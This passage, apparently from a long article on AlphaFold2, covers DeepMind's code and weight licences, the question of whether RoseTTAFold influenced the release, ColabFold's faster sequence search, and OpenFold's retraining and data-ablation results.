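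The published description made this feasible. The paper's supplement sets out the network in 32 numbered algorithms. It runs to 61 pages, according to *Publications, GitHub code and database*, a course page from the Belgian research institute VIB. Jumper and colleagues also gave the main training settings. They trained the network on crops of 256 residues, in batches of 128, for about 10 million samples, then fine-tuned it on crops of 384 residues.

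A paper's description can differ from the program itself. AlQuraishi, one of the paper's reviewers, published a long commentary, *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, just over a week after the release. He initially wrote that AlphaFold2 trained on pairs of separate stretches cut from the same protein, but a reader asked where the paper mentioned this, and it did not. The manuscript he had reviewed described the technique, but DeepMind had removed the description from the final version because the CASP14 model hadn't used it. The reader replied that the released models might include similar undocumented changes, and that nobody could check without the training code.

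The release was also only partly open source. DeepMind released the code under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use, but the weights under CC BY-NC 4.0, which does not. Alvarez's *Merge branch 'deepmind:main' into main*, a record of changes to a copy of the repository, preserves the original wording, "non-commercial use only". Portside's repost is right that companies could freely use the source code, but the code can't predict structures without the weights.

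DeepMind later changed the licence on the weights to CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use with attribution. Google DeepMind's *Releases*, the repository's change log, lists the change under version 2.1.2, with a note that the weights stayed the same. That version came after AlphaFold-Multimer, whose preprint dates from October 2021. So for at least the first few months, a company needed DeepMind's permission or its own weights to use AlphaFold2 commercially. This gave outsiders a practical reason to retrain a model they could already download.

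### What the paper added to the talk

Researchers who had spent months guessing at the design disagreed about how much they learned from the paper. The Oxford student was disappointed. He thought its ideas matched what DeepMind had disclosed at CASP14, and that Georgy Derevyanko, who led an early reimplementation called OpenFold2 (a different project from the later OpenFold), had worked out the main elements right after the conference. He described the rest as "superb engineering".

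The paper left AlQuraishi more impressed than before. In December 2020 he could not work out how the network turned pairwise distances into a first set of coordinates. The paper showed that the network builds the structure mainly from a simpler list, with one entry per residue, rather than from the pair table. The network derives this list from the top row of the alignment table, and the pair table feeds information into it throughout the run.

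He was also surprised by how little the invariant point attention seemed to matter. DeepMind had retrained the network without various components to measure what each contributed. Without this attention, the network was nearly as accurate as long as it still recycled its output. Accuracy fell considerably only when DeepMind removed both the attention and the recycling. Outsiders had put a great deal of work into networks that respect the symmetry of space, as this attention does, partly because DeepMind had advertised the feature at CASP14.

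Another surprise was that AlphaFold2 does not force the three sides of a triangle to be consistent, a rule AlQuraishi's own group had been trying to enforce mathematically. AlphaFold2 only makes it easy for pairs that share a residue to exchange information, and learns the rest.

The two reactions can be reconciled, because the student was asking whether the paper contained new principles, while AlQuraishi was asking how the parts fitted together and which ones mattered most. The volunteers knew the principles but still had no competitive trained model by July. The student and AlQuraishi both credited DeepMind's engineering, though the student thought that its access to computing power had mattered too. AlQuraishi had expected DeepMind to brute-force the computationally demanding parts, but instead found careful methods for avoiding that computation, which he thought academia would find hardest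 to copy. Baek gave a similar explanation for RoseTTAFold's shortfall: "We don't have any deep-learning engineers in our lab." After 15 July, other groups could read and reuse a good part of DeepMind's engineering.

### The AlphaFold database

A week after releasing the code, DeepMind and EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) launched a free database of about 350,000 predicted structures. According to Chemistry World's *Machine learning delivers ‘human genome’ moment for proteins*, these covered the roughly 20,000 human proteins and the proteins of 20 other organisms, such as the fruit fly and the bacterium *E. coli*. The PDB held about half as many entries after half a century of experiments, though an experimental structure is much better evidence than a prediction.

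Each prediction comes with pLDDT and a second confidence measure, the predicted aligned error. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues define it for a pair of residues as the expected error in the position of one when the predicted and true structures are aligned on the other. Low error between residues in two different domains indicates a confident prediction of how those domains sit relative to each other. If the error is high, users should ignore the domains' predicted arrangement, even when each domain looks reliable on its own.

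DeepMind planned from the start to extend the database to more than 100 million proteins. The review *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* reports that it has since grown to over 214 million but leaves out viruses. Other groups have made their own predictions for viral proteins, and the largest of their collections has more than 351,000 predictions.

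From the beginning, EMBL-EBI's *License and Disclaimer* has allowed academic and commercial use of the predictions. In 2021, a drug company could therefore freely use AlphaFold2's structure of a human protein from the database, but the licence on the weights barred it from running the same model on a new protein for commercial purposes. Biologists whose proteins were already in the database now had little need to run any predictor.

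### Did RoseTTAFold force DeepMind's hand?

The timing made many people suspicious. DeepMind had published no details for more than six months when a university group came close to its result and offered the method to everyone. Within three days, Hassabis promised broad access. DeepMind released the code a month later, on the same day that the RoseTTAFold paper appeared. The Oxford student suggested in the first version of his post that RoseTTAFold might have put pressure on DeepMind to release the full code.

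He withdrew the suggestion after "a reputable source" told him that DeepMind had already promised open source code in the manuscript it submitted on 11 May, five weeks before the RoseTTAFold preprint. AlQuraishi, writing under his own name, also said that DeepMind had planned the release well before the preprint, and he found it "humorous" that people saw it as a response to RoseTTAFold. He had been reading the manuscript as a reviewer for a couple of months. He had also been among the sharpest critics of DeepMind's secrecy in December, so he had no obvious wish to flatter the company.

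This is good evidence against the simplest version of the story, in which DeepMind meant to keep the code private and changed its mind in June. The two accounts may not be independent, since the student's unnamed source could have been AlQuraishi or another reviewer, but both fit DeepMind's undisputed public promise of December 2020.

Neither AlQuraishi nor the student mentions the weights, though. AlQuraishi wrote about "open sourcing" and the student about "open source code", and a company can publish code without the weights. The weights were the part that let outsiders match AlphaFold2's accuracy immediately, and it is unclear whether the May manuscript already promised them.

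The testimony also doesn't show whether RoseTTAFold changed the release date. The AlphaFold2 paper came out about nine weeks after submission, which is fast given its long supplement. DeepMind or Nature may have hurried once a competing paper was on its way to Science, but the importance of the result would have given the editors reason to hurry anyway. DeepMind's promise to share was also vague about timing. Showing that the preprint changed the date would require the schedule DeepMind had in mind before 15 June, which nobody has published.

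DeepMind may also have expected competition from the start, since other groups had caught up with the first AlphaFold and volunteers were openly trying to rebuild AlphaFold2. A company that expects rivals to catch up loses less by publishing, so competition could have influenced the plan long before RoseTTAFold existed. The RoseTTAFold preprint probably had its clearest effect on the timing of Hassabis's statement of 18 June. He could have announced at any time since May that the paper was under review, and he did so three days after a rival had attracted attention.

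Journal publication did not guarantee a full release. DeepMind first published AlphaFold 3, the next version, without code or weights, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

### A lead given away

The testimony favours the view that DeepMind had always meant to release AlphaFold2, or at least its code, and that RoseTTAFold did not force it to. If so, DeepMind gave up its exclusive hold on the method by choice, and the release shows much less about what its rivals could do than a forced release would have. A forced release would have meant that a university group ended that hold merely by coming close to matching AlphaFold2, which would have been an impressive result for the outsiders and a warning to any company that hopes to live off a similar breakthrough.

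The release also cut short a useful test of whether outside groups could match AlphaFold2 on their own. RoseTTAFold is the best measure of what they could do before the release, and it had not matched AlphaFold2's accuracy. Baker's group might have closed the gap within another year or stalled on details that the supplement later explained, but after 15 July 2021 researchers had little reason to find out.

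Soon after CASP14, AlQuraishi told a friend that academic groups would have needed ten years to achieve what DeepMind did, while the friend thought two. After reading the paper, he settled on at least five or six. This is one expert's guess about how long academic groups would have taken to arrive at AlphaFold2 without DeepMind's talk to guide them. He warned against measuring their pace by RoseTTAFold's improvement over trRosetta, and preferred to compare Baker's entries at CASP13 and CASP14. He added that even the improvement between those entries owed much to the first AlphaFold.

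## ColabFold, which made predictions free and fast

ColabFold runs the weights that DeepMind released in July 2021, or RoseTTAFold's if the user prefers, so it made AlphaFold2's accuracy available to more people but did not reproduce it independently. One of the ColabFold paper's referees made a similar point in Nature Methods' *Peer Review Information*, attributing the results mostly to "the AlphaFold2 codebase itself". The referee still considered ColabFold an important contribution because it gave non-technical users an easy way to run the models.

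Milot Mirdita, Sergey Ovchinnikov and Martin Steinegger led the project from a Max Planck institute in Germany, Harvard University and Seoul National University. ColabFold's update log begins on 16 August 2021, so people were using the service within about a month of DeepMind's release.

### Two terabytes of sequences

A biologist who wanted to run AlphaFold2 in July 2021 needed more than 2 TB of storage for its sequence databases. Searching them could take hours for a single protein, as Mirdita, Schütze and colleagues (2022) explain in *ColabFold*. Running the network then required a GPU with a lot of memory, even for a protein of about 1,000 residues, which is a fairly common size.

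Google Colaboratory, or Colab, already let anyone with a Google account use a GPU for free. It runs notebooks, documents that mix text with working code, on Google's computers. The databases were harder to deal with. DeepMind released its own Colab notebook, which searched an environmental database one-eighth of the original size, but the searches were still slow and the predictions were less accurate.

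### A shared search server

ColabFold moved the search for related sequences to a shared server. The notebook sends a protein's sequence to the server, gets back an alignment and runs AlphaFold2's network on one of Google's GPUs. The server keeps its databases in memory, so users don't have to download or load them.

The server uses MMseqs2, a search program that Steinegger and Johannes Söding published in 2017. AlphaFold2's own search tools, HMMer and HHblits, compare the query at least roughly with every database entry. MMseqs2 looks up short stretches of the query, and similar variants of them, in an index. According to *GPU-accelerated homology search with MMseqs2* (Kallenborn, Chacon and colleagues, 2025), it considers a database sequence further only if two of these short matches follow each other at the same offset. MMseqs2 then has to do the slow work of aligning sequences with gaps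 for only a small part of the database.

MMseqs2 searches in three rounds. Between rounds, it turns the hits into a profile, which records how well each amino acid fits at each position, and uses that profile for the next search. This finds relatives too distant to match the original sequence.

The server also searches fewer sequences. UniRef100, a public collection, has 277.5 million, many of them closely related. ColabFold uses a clustered version and searches only its 29.3 million consensus sequences, one per cluster. When a consensus sequence matches the query, the server retrieves and aligns the members of that cluster too. This makes the search about ten times faster and, according to Mirdita and colleagues, more sensitive.

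The environmental databases, the Big Fantastic Database and MGnify, were too large to keep in memory. Together they had about 2.5 billion sequences and would have needed about 517 GB. The developers merged them into 182 million clusters and kept only the ten most diverse sequences in each, which left 513 million sequences that fit into 84 GB. This loses little accuracy because near-copies of a sequence add little information about which positions change together.

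The developers then added proteins from environmental samples of viruses and eukaryotes (organisms such as fungi and algae), which the older databases covered poorly. The enlarged version, ColabFoldDB, has about 739 million sequences. It gives more diverse alignments for protein families with fewer than 30 known members, where AlphaFold2 needs them most.

A search can still return more sequences than a free Colab machine has memory for, so the server filters the results. It sorts them into five bands by how similar they are to the query, from 0–20% identical up to 80–100%, and keeps up to 3,000 of the most diverse sequences in each band. The server uses bands because an earlier filter, introduced in August 2021, kept only the 1,000 most diverse sequences overall. That filter discarded many close relatives of the query and made some large alignments worse. The developers fixed it on 21 August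 and advised everyone who had submitted a protein since the 16th to resubmit it.

### Less waste in running the network

Before AlphaFold2's network can run, the software compiles it for the exact size of the input. DeepMind's program compiled each of its five models separately. ColabFold compiles one model and swaps in the weights of the others, which saves seven minutes per protein. When it uses templates, it has to compile two models and saves five minutes.

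For batches, ColabFold sorts the proteins by length and pads each input by 10%. It can then reuse the network compiled for a protein of 300 residues on one of 320.

ColabFold can also stop early. By default, AlphaFold2 runs five models and recycles each one's output three times, which makes 20 passes in total. Mirdita and colleagues noticed that when the network was very confident, all five models often gave equally confident structures, sometimes without any recycling. They added an option to stop as soon as a prediction reaches a chosen pLDDT, such as 85, so an easy protein may need only one pass.

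Users can also run more recycles than the default. Raising the number of recycles from 3 to 12 increased ColabFold's average TM-score on the CASP14 targets from 0.887 to 0.898. Predictions improved the most for proteins with little alignment information.

### Accuracy on the CASP14 targets

Mirdita and colleagues compared ColabFold with AlphaFold2 on 91 domains from 65 CASP14 targets. The two were almost equally accurate, with mean TM-scores of 0.887 for ColabFold and 0.888 for AlphaFold2. RoseTTAFold's network scored much lower with the same alignments, so ColabFold's accuracy depends heavily on DeepMind's weights.

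On the 20 free-modelling targets, ColabFold scored 0.826, the full AlphaFold2 scored 0.79, and DeepMind's own Colab notebook scored 0.744. ColabFold's higher score is weak evidence that its alignments were better than AlphaFold2's, because its developers had used these targets to tune the search and may have chosen settings that happen to suit these proteins.

The sample is also small, and a referee pointed out that the most obvious differences came from a few targets. On one of them, T1043, ColabFold with the merged environmental database did substantially better than AlphaFold2, but it did poorly with the larger ColabFoldDB. If better alignments had caused the improvement, it should have persisted with the larger database.

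The averages also imply that ColabFold did slightly worse than AlphaFold2 on the remaining targets, scoring about 0.91 compared with 0.93. This may be because AlphaFold2 had templates in this test and ColabFold did not. ColabFold also did badly on target T1084, scoring 0.457, but it would have scored 0.872 with one of MMseqs2's filters switched off.

Kallenborn and colleagues, who include Mirdita and Steinegger, did not reproduce the win when they ran both systems without templates on 20 free-modelling targets from CASP14. Both had TM-scores of about 0.70. ColabFold also competed in CASP16, a blind test held in 2024, and came 11th on hard protein domains, according to the review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

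### Forty times, five times or ninety times faster

Mirdita and colleagues give separate speed figures for ColabFold's search, single predictions and batches. The search alone is 40 to 60 times faster than AlphaFold2's. A single prediction, search and network together, is only about five times faster on average, because the network still takes time. Predicting structures in batches is about 90 times faster, thanks to early stopping and the reuse of compiled models.

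The batch figure comes from predicting nearly all the proteins of *Methanocaldococcus jannaschii*, an archaeal microbe. The developers excluded 25 proteins longer than 1,000 residues, which left 1,762 with an average length of 268. The search took 113 minutes on a 24-core machine with 512 GB of memory, and the network took 46 hours on one Titan RTX, a high-end consumer graphics card. The total of 48 hours comes to about 98 seconds per protein, of which the search took less than four.

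AlphaFold2 ran at one-ninetieth of that speed and would have needed about 180 days. ColabFold's developers estimated this by timing it on 50 of the proteins and extrapolating.

Early stopping made the batch 3.7 times faster than ColabFold's default settings and appears to have reduced accuracy only slightly. On the 50 sampled proteins, the average pLDDT was 89.33 with early stopping and 90.68 for AlphaFold2. But pLDDT is the network's own estimate of its accuracy, and the predictions were not compared with experimental structures here. The microbe's proteins suited early stopping because most were short and their predictions had high confidence scores. Longer or less familiar proteins would take more time.

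The first version of the paper claimed 40 hours, using a search machine with 128 cores and 2 TB of memory. A referee called this "a ridiculous overselling of results" and doubted that an ordinary user could repeat it. The developers agreed that the machine was oversized and reran the test on the smaller one, where the search took 113 minutes instead of 58. They also made clear that the figure was for the version that users install on their own computers, so someone who pastes one sequence into the free notebook should not expect an answer in 98 seconds.

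The same referee objected that the paper claimed to make protein folding accessible "to all" even though DeepMind's licence excluded commercial users. After DeepMind changed the licence, ColabFold's developers removed the non-commercial clause from their own databases too.

### Complexes before AlphaFold-Multimer

DeepMind had trained AlphaFold2 on single chains, and the July 2021 release had no option for predicting how several proteins fit together. Users soon found workarounds. Yoshitaka Moriwaki, who later joined the ColabFold project, posted on Twitter that AlphaFold2 could predict a complex of two proteins if the user joined their sequences with a long, flexible linker. The network then treats the pair as one protein, and it often folds both parts correctly and places them against each other.

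Baek, who had led the work on RoseTTAFold, posted a simpler method that puts a jump in the residue numbering between two proteins instead of a linker. AlphaFold2 numbers the residues along the chain and uses the differences between these numbers to measure how far apart two residues are in the sequence. It treats all differences of 32 or more as the same, so a large enough jump makes two proteins look like distant parts of one chain, or like separate chains. In Mirdita's 2021 talk *ColabFold*, a protein of six residues has the numbers 1 to 6, and a second copy has 207 to 212. RoseTTAFold already used this trick, and it worked on AlphaFold2 without retraining.

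Moriwaki's Twitter message dates from 19 July and Baek's from 20 July, both within five days of the release, according to the posting times encoded in Twitter's post numbers. DeepMind's preprint on AlphaFold-Multimer appeared about 11 weeks later. ColabFold's developers say theirs was the first system that let researchers predict complexes with AlphaFold2.

When an alignment covers two different proteins, it helps to put sequences from the same species in the same row, so that the network can detect changes in one protein that go with changes in the other. Mirdita gave the example of H1065, a CASP target made of two proteins. One of the five models was right with separate alignments, about three were right with paired rows, and all five were right with both kinds of alignment together.

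The user still had to know how many copies of a protein belonged in the complex. When given eight copies of a protein that assembles in groups of six, ColabFold predicted a group of eight.

ColabFold switched to AlphaFold-Multimer as its main method for complexes on 11 November 2021. In a test on 17 complexes, AlphaFold-Multimer was the most accurate overall, though the numbering trick did better on some. Researchers also used ColabFold's predicted complexes to help work out the structure of the human nuclear pore, a huge assembly that controls what enters and leaves the cell nucleus.

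Because outsiders had the trained weights, they could test ideas like these the same day.

### Who uses it

ColabFold had predicted more than 400,000 structures by the time of Mirdita's 2021 talk. That is more than the AlphaFold database held when it opened (about 350,000), although users may have submitted some proteins to ColabFold more than once.

Other software has since built on ColabFold. Phenix, a program for determining structures from experimental data, offers an AlphaFold server that relies on MMseqs2 alignments and scripts derived from ColabFold. The server had run 166,708 jobs by June 2026. The developers of ChimeraX, a program for viewing molecules, also switched to ColabFold. Goddard's *Change AlphaFold prediction to use ColabFold for 5x faster runs* says they did so because predictions would be five to ten times faster without losing quality.

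In 2026 ColabFold still has a main notebook for AlphaFold2, alongside one for ESMFold. It also has experimental notebooks for RoseTTAFold2 and newer models such as Boltz, and it can export alignments in AlphaFold 3's format. Its search server is therefore now useful to people who don't run AlphaFold2.

### Searching on graphics cards

In September 2025, Kallenborn and colleagues, several of them at the chip maker NVIDIA, described a version of MMseqs2 that runs on GPUs. It replaces the index of short matches with a simple comparison against every sequence in the database, because GPUs are very fast at such repetitive work.

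The comparison ignores gaps. Let Q[i, a] be the score for placing amino acid a at position i of the query, and let sⱼ be the amino acid at position j of the database sequence. The program fills in a table:

M[i, j] = max(M[i − 1, j − 1] + Q[i, sⱼ], 0)

Each entry adds the score of one more pair of residues to the running total along a diagonal, and the total resets to zero if it becomes negative. The highest entry in the table is the score of the best matching stretch. Each entry depends on only one entry in the row above, so a GPU can calculate a whole row at once. Sequences with high scores then get a full alignment with gaps.

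The GPU version needs about one byte of memory per residue instead of seven. On the 20 CASP14 targets, it produced alignments 5.4 times faster than ColabFold's usual search and 176.3 times faster than AlphaFold2's. With it, ColabFold completed predictions 1.65 times faster than with its usual search and 31.8 times faster than AlphaFold2.

Kallenborn and colleagues attribute the gain over AlphaFold2 mainly to the search, but their figures show that running the network more efficiently also mattered a lot. The search took up 83% of AlphaFold2's total time, so even an instant search would have made it only about six times faster. To be 31.8 times faster, ColabFold must also have run the network roughly six times faster. The search now takes 14.7% of the total time, so removing it entirely would speed up predictions by only about another 17%.

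People who run ColabFold on their own machines can use the GPU search. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe a package that comes with ColabFold's databases already indexed.

### Google's notebooks and a donated server

The free service depends on Google Colab's GPUs, which Google assigns to users and could restrict at any time. The GPU's memory limits how long a protein can be. With 16 GB, the limit is now about 2,000 residues, up from about 1,400 in an earlier version.

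Users can also run ColabFold outside Colab. The public research platform UseGalaxy.org added it in August 2024 (Galaxy's *ColabFold*, 2024), and a Czech service offers it through a web form (Foldify's *ColabFold*). Anyone with a suitable graphics card can install it on their own computer.

The search server is harder to replace. The Korean Bioinformation Center provided a new one in July 2022, and faulty hardware later caused failures on 26 December and 3 January. The server is free, but it limits how many requests each user can send, and ColabFold's wiki asks people not to use it for large projects. The wiki also warns that some users may not be allowed to send their sequences to an outside server, which could rule it out for a company working on a secret drug target.

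Other programs that depend on ColabFold's server fail when it does. In December 2025, Kaser (2025) reported in *ChimeraX Boltz prediction running eternally or failing submission to MSA server* that his Boltz predictions were getting stuck. Boltz is a different model from AlphaFold2, but ChimeraX was getting the alignments for it from ColabFold's server. Tom Goddard, a ChimeraX developer, replied that there was "no substitute for that server". The server was working again by the next day.

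Setting up a private copy is possible but inconvenient. The databases take up 940 GB, and ColabFold's developers recommend 2 TB of memory for a server that answers single requests quickly. They advise most people not to set one up. The Steinegger Lab also distributes the databases through Amazon's registry of open data, so they would remain available if the server were lost.

The GPU search makes a private copy more practical. Goddard tested it on a computer with 64 GB of memory and an Nvidia 4090 gaming card. Each alignment took about 30 seconds in a batch of 500, much the same as on the public server, but about five minutes when run alone. He still found the system difficult to set up.

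## OpenFold, Uni-Fold and HelixFold, trained again from scratch

ColabFold made DeepMind's weights easier to run, but anyone who wanted a model that had learned something different still had to train one, and DeepMind had not released its training code or alignments. Three groups trained new weights for AlphaFold2's design during 2022, and all three reported about the same accuracy as the original. OpenFold came from an academic collaboration centred on Columbia and Harvard universities, Uni-Fold from DP Technology, a Beijing company that runs a drug-design service, and HelixFold from the Chinese internet company Baidu.

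### Why retrain a model that anyone could download

DeepMind had made AlphaFold-Multimer by retraining AlphaFold2's design on protein complexes, and this worked better overall than the residue-numbering trick. Outside groups had AlphaFold2's weights but no training code, so they had no practical way to do the same. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) points out that without that code, a group could not adapt AlphaFold2 to predict how a protein binds a small molecule, such as a drug.

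Scientists also wanted to know how the network learns and how much it depends on its training data. The released weights contain no record of the training process. Researchers also can't use them to tell whether AlphaFold2 works on unfamiliar folds or mostly reproduces familiar ones, because DeepMind trained it on the whole PDB. To find out, they have to remove a kind of fold from the training data, retrain the network and test it on that fold.

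Until DeepMind changed the licence on its weights, commercial use was another reason to retrain AlphaFold2. OpenFold's licences allow commercial use of both the code and the weights.

### The same network in another program

Ahdritz and colleagues built OpenFold by rewriting AlphaFold2 in PyTorch, the most widely used software for building neural networks. DeepMind had used Google's JAX. They changed nothing that would alter the network's calculations, so OpenFold and AlphaFold2 can run each other's weights. If DeepMind's weights produce the right structures in OpenFold, the network was copied correctly, and any shortfall after retraining must come from the data or the training procedure.

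They did change how the program uses memory. AlphaFold2 has only about 93 million weights, which is small for a modern network, but its intermediate results are very large. When it updates the pair table in triangles, it considers every pair of residues together with every third residue. For a stretch of 384 residues, that makes 384³, or about 57 million, combinations. The network computes four numbers for each, stores each number in two bytes, and repeats this in all 48 blocks. *FastFold* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a paper on faster training, puts the total at more than 20 GB for a single protein. During training, OpenFold and AlphaFold2 both store few of these numbers and recompute the rest when needed.

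The memory savings also helped with predictions. OpenFold ran three to four times as fast as AlphaFold2 on one GPU and could handle proteins and complexes of more than 4,000 residues, while AlphaFold2 ran out of memory beyond 2,500.

### Four million hours of alignments

Training requires an alignment for every protein as well as the PDB's public structures. In *OpenProteinSet*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2023) describe the collection of alignments they built to replace DeepMind's unreleased one and first made public in June 2022. It has three alignments, from different databases, for each of about 140,000 distinct protein chains in the PDB, and 16 million more for Uniclust30, a public collection that groups related sequences into clusters. The alignments took more than four million hours of computation.

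The 16 million alignments served mainly as a pool for choosing the second part of the training data, the proteins with predicted structures. The group wanted large alignments that overlapped as little as possible. It found the protein that appeared in the most other alignments, removed that protein's own alignment, and repeated this until every remaining protein appeared only in its own alignment. It then dropped proteins shorter than 200 or longer than 1,024 residues, and those with fewer than 200 aligned sequences.

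The filtering left 270,262 proteins, compared with the 355,993 that DeepMind got from the same database. Ahdritz and colleagues suspect that they interpreted the first filtering step differently from DeepMind, because the AlphaFold2 paper describes it ambiguously. They found only a handful of such gaps in the paper.

The OpenFold group predicted the structures with DeepMind's released weights. Repeating DeepMind's self-distillation would have meant training a preliminary network first, in another long and expensive run. Because the group distilled from AlphaFold2 instead, OpenFold did not learn entirely from scratch. Its weights were new, but about three-quarters of its training examples were AlphaFold2's predictions.

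Some short training runs suggest how much the shortcut mattered. Ahdritz and colleagues trained 15 models on only the PDB part of the data, for 10,000 steps each, compared with more than 75,000 for a full run. On 180 CAMEO proteins, they report an average lDDT-Cα of 0.866 for these models and 0.907 for the fully trained one. The short runs used none of AlphaFold2's predicted structures, so a group without DeepMind's weights could have reached most of the full model's accuracy. Longer training presumably accounts for part of the remaining difference. Self-distillation could have closed more of it, but would have required the extra run.

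### Training on 44 GPUs

The group trained OpenFold on 44 NVIDIA A100 GPUs with 40 GB of memory each. Each GPU could hold only one protein at a time, so a round covered 44 proteins. DeepMind had adjusted AlphaFold2's weights after every 128 proteins. To stay close to that number, the group combined the results of three rounds, or 132 proteins, before each adjustment.

The PDB contributed about 132,000 unique chains. In the predicted structures, the group masked residues with a pLDDT below 50 so that the network would not learn from AlphaFold2's least reliable predictions.

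Training had three phases. The first and longest followed DeepMind's published settings for crop size and number of samples, with up to 128 sequences in the main alignment table. The second, fine-tuning, used 1.5 million samples with longer crops and up to 512 sequences. It also added a penalty for physically impossible structures, such as those with overlapping atoms. The third used 500,000 samples to train the network to estimate the TM-score of its own predictions.

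Fine-tuning did little for average accuracy, even on proteins longer than 500 residues. It mostly removed violations of basic chemistry, and did so soon after it began. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that other groups could shorten this phase without losing much.

In some training runs, lDDT-Cα stayed between 0.30 and 0.35, sometimes for more than 10,000 steps, and then suddenly rose above 0.8. The group fixed this by changing how it applied AlphaFold2's main loss, the frame-aligned point error, which RoseTTAFold2 later borrowed. AlphaFold2 caps this error at a fixed maximum in 90% of training batches. Slightly reducing an error that is over the cap doesn't lower the loss, so the network learns nothing from that residue. Early in training, most residues are far from their correct positions, so a capped batch is almost useless. The group instead capped the error for about 90% of the proteins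 within each batch, so the network could learn from every batch. All 15 test runs then learned quickly, compared with two of five under the old rule. The group could not tell whether the original problem came from AlphaFold2's design or from a mistake in its own code.

The main run, which came before this remedy, also had a bug. Throughout the first phase, it discarded the templates of every protein with a predicted structure. The group fixed this for the later phases, but the finished model still uses templates less well than AlphaFold2 does. It seems not to use the template's amino-acid sequence, and it does worse on some tasks that depend on that sequence. Follow-up runs without the bug used templates normally, but the group did not retrain the main model because it could not afford to.

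### Parity on CAMEO and CASP15

The first comparison with AlphaFold2 used nearly 200 structures from CAMEO, collected over the three months up to 16 January 2022. Ahdritz and colleagues report that OpenFold had an average lDDT-Cα of 0.911 and AlphaFold2 had 0.913, and that the two also scored very similarly on individual proteins.

This test slightly favours OpenFold. For its final models, the group chose ten versions of its network from points in training when the score on these same CAMEO proteins peaked. The training data also ran to December 2021, within the three months of the test, although the group describes the test proteins as unseen.

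CASP15, the 2022 round of the blind test, gives a cleaner comparison because its targets came after the training data. OpenFold was still in training for much of the competition, so the group ran it on 90 domains afterwards. OpenFold's mean GDT_TS was 73.8 (95% confidence interval 68.6 to 78.8) and AlphaFold2's was 74.6 (69.7 to 79.2). The intervals are wide mainly because some proteins are much harder than others, and on their own they don't rule out a difference of several points. Comparing the models on each domain is more informative, and OpenFold did at least as well as AlphaFold2 on exactly half of them. This is good evidence that the two models are about equally accurate on average, though the template bug means they are not interchangeable for every purpose.

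OpenFold began well before its journal paper came out on 14 May 2024. An early version of the code dates from November 2021, the training data from June 2022 and the preprint from November 2022.

### What the last few percent cost

OpenFold's full training run took about 50,000 GPU hours, but the model reached about 90% of its final accuracy after only 1,500 and about 95% after 2,500. On 44 GPUs, that is roughly a day and a half for 90%, two and a half days for 95% and seven weeks for the full run.

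If an A100 rents for $2 an hour, the 50,000 GPU hours of a full run cost about $100,000, and the run to 90% costs about $3,000. These figures leave out the alignments, failed runs and salaries. The alignments are harder to price. Their search programs used four million hours on ordinary processors, which is 80 times the GPU hours of a full run, but each hour is much cheaper.

A university group could perhaps raise $100,000 for one training run, but it would struggle to repeat the run whenever it found a mistake. OpenFold's developers left known errors in their main model even though they had computing from several donors, including the Flatiron Institute (a private research institute in New York), NVIDIA, and Stability AI (a company known for image generators). Many laboratories could afford dozens of runs if each cost a few thousand dollars.

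The learning curve also helps explain why matching AlphaFold2's accuracy was so much harder than approaching it. With the right design, a model could reach 95% of that accuracy with little computing, but matching it took about 20 times as much. Limited hardware could therefore plausibly explain the last part of a gap like RoseTTAFold's, but it is a less convincing explanation for a large gap.

### How the network learns to fold

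Because the group had the training code, it could save the network at many points during training and examine its predictions at each one. OpenFold learned short pieces of a protein before it learned whole proteins. After 1,000 steps, the average GDT_TS was above 50 for fragments of ten residues and below 10 for complete structures. By step 3,000 these scores had risen to about 90 and 70, and by the end of training they were about ten points apart. The earliest predictions looked like the final structure flattened into fewer dimensions. They first stretched out along a line, then spread into a plane, and finally filled three dimensions.

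Proteins are built largely from two repeating patterns, the coiled alpha helix and the beta sheet, in which stretches of the chain lie side by side. OpenFold learned helices first, then sheets, then other patterns, roughly in order from most to least common. Most helices appeared all at once instead of growing from short pieces.

Oddly, the helices and sheets became recognisable only after the overall shape had nearly settled. This may be partly an effect of the measurement. The group identified the patterns with DSSP, a standard program that looks for particular hydrogen bonds and misses a helix whose atoms are slightly out of place. OpenFold may have been placing helices roughly correctly well before DSSP could detect them.

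### Training on 1,000 proteins

To test whether AlphaFold2 needed all of the PDB, the product of decades of expensive experiments, the group trained OpenFold on random samples ranging from 17,000 chains down to 1,000. It trained each model for at least 7,000 steps and left out the predicted structures because they would have carried information from the rest of the PDB.

When trained on 10,000 chains, about 7.6% of the full set, OpenFold passed an lDDT-Cα of 0.81 within 7,000 steps. A model trained on all the data peaked at 0.83 after 20,000 steps. With 1,000 chains, 0.76% of the data, OpenFold still reached 0.64. The first AlphaFold, trained on more than 100,000 chains, had a median of 0.62 when it won CASP13 in 2018. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold2's design needs only a hundredth as much data as its predecessor.

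That comparison favors the new design because the 0.64 was measured on CAMEO proteins, which are easier on average than the CASP13 targets used for the 0.62. On the same test, the model trained on 1,000 chains might well have scored below the first AlphaFold. The comparison between small and large samples is more reliable because all of those models were tested on the same proteins. It shows that cutting the data by more than nine-tenths hardly affected the early part of the learning curve.

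However, nobody trained the 10,000-chain model to the end, so it is unclear whether it would have reached 0.91 or stalled well below. Ahdritz and colleagues also caution that lDDT does not capture everything a model learns. Models with so little training don't pick up the rarer structural patterns, and they are poor at distinguishing good candidate structures from bad ones, which the full model learns to do slowly.

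### Leaving out whole families of folds

A random sample of 1,000 chains still includes many kinds of protein, so the group ran a harder test using CATH, which classifies protein domains by shape. CATH has four broad classes, such as domains made mainly of helices or mainly of sheets. These divide into 42 architectures, which describe the general arrangement of the helices and sheets, and 1,385 topologies, which also describe how the chain connects them.

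In one experiment, the group set aside 100 topologies for testing and trained OpenFold on some or all of the others. In another, it set aside five architectures. It ran all of these models without templates, so that they could not simply copy a structure of the kind they had never seen. For a fair comparison, it then scored every model on the usual CAMEO proteins:

| Share of the remaining categories used in training | lDDT-Cα, topologies | lDDT-Cα, architectures |
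|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.806 | 0.795 |
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.763 |
| 10% | 0.678 | 0.627 |
| 5% | 0.567 | 0.586 |

Removing half of the categories from the training data did little harm, but removing 90% did a lot. Variety mattered more than the number of chains, since a model trained on about 6,400 chains from 10% of the topologies did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains chosen at random. Even the model trained on the smallest architecture sample, which contained a single architecture, still peaked near 0.6 on architectures absent from its training data.

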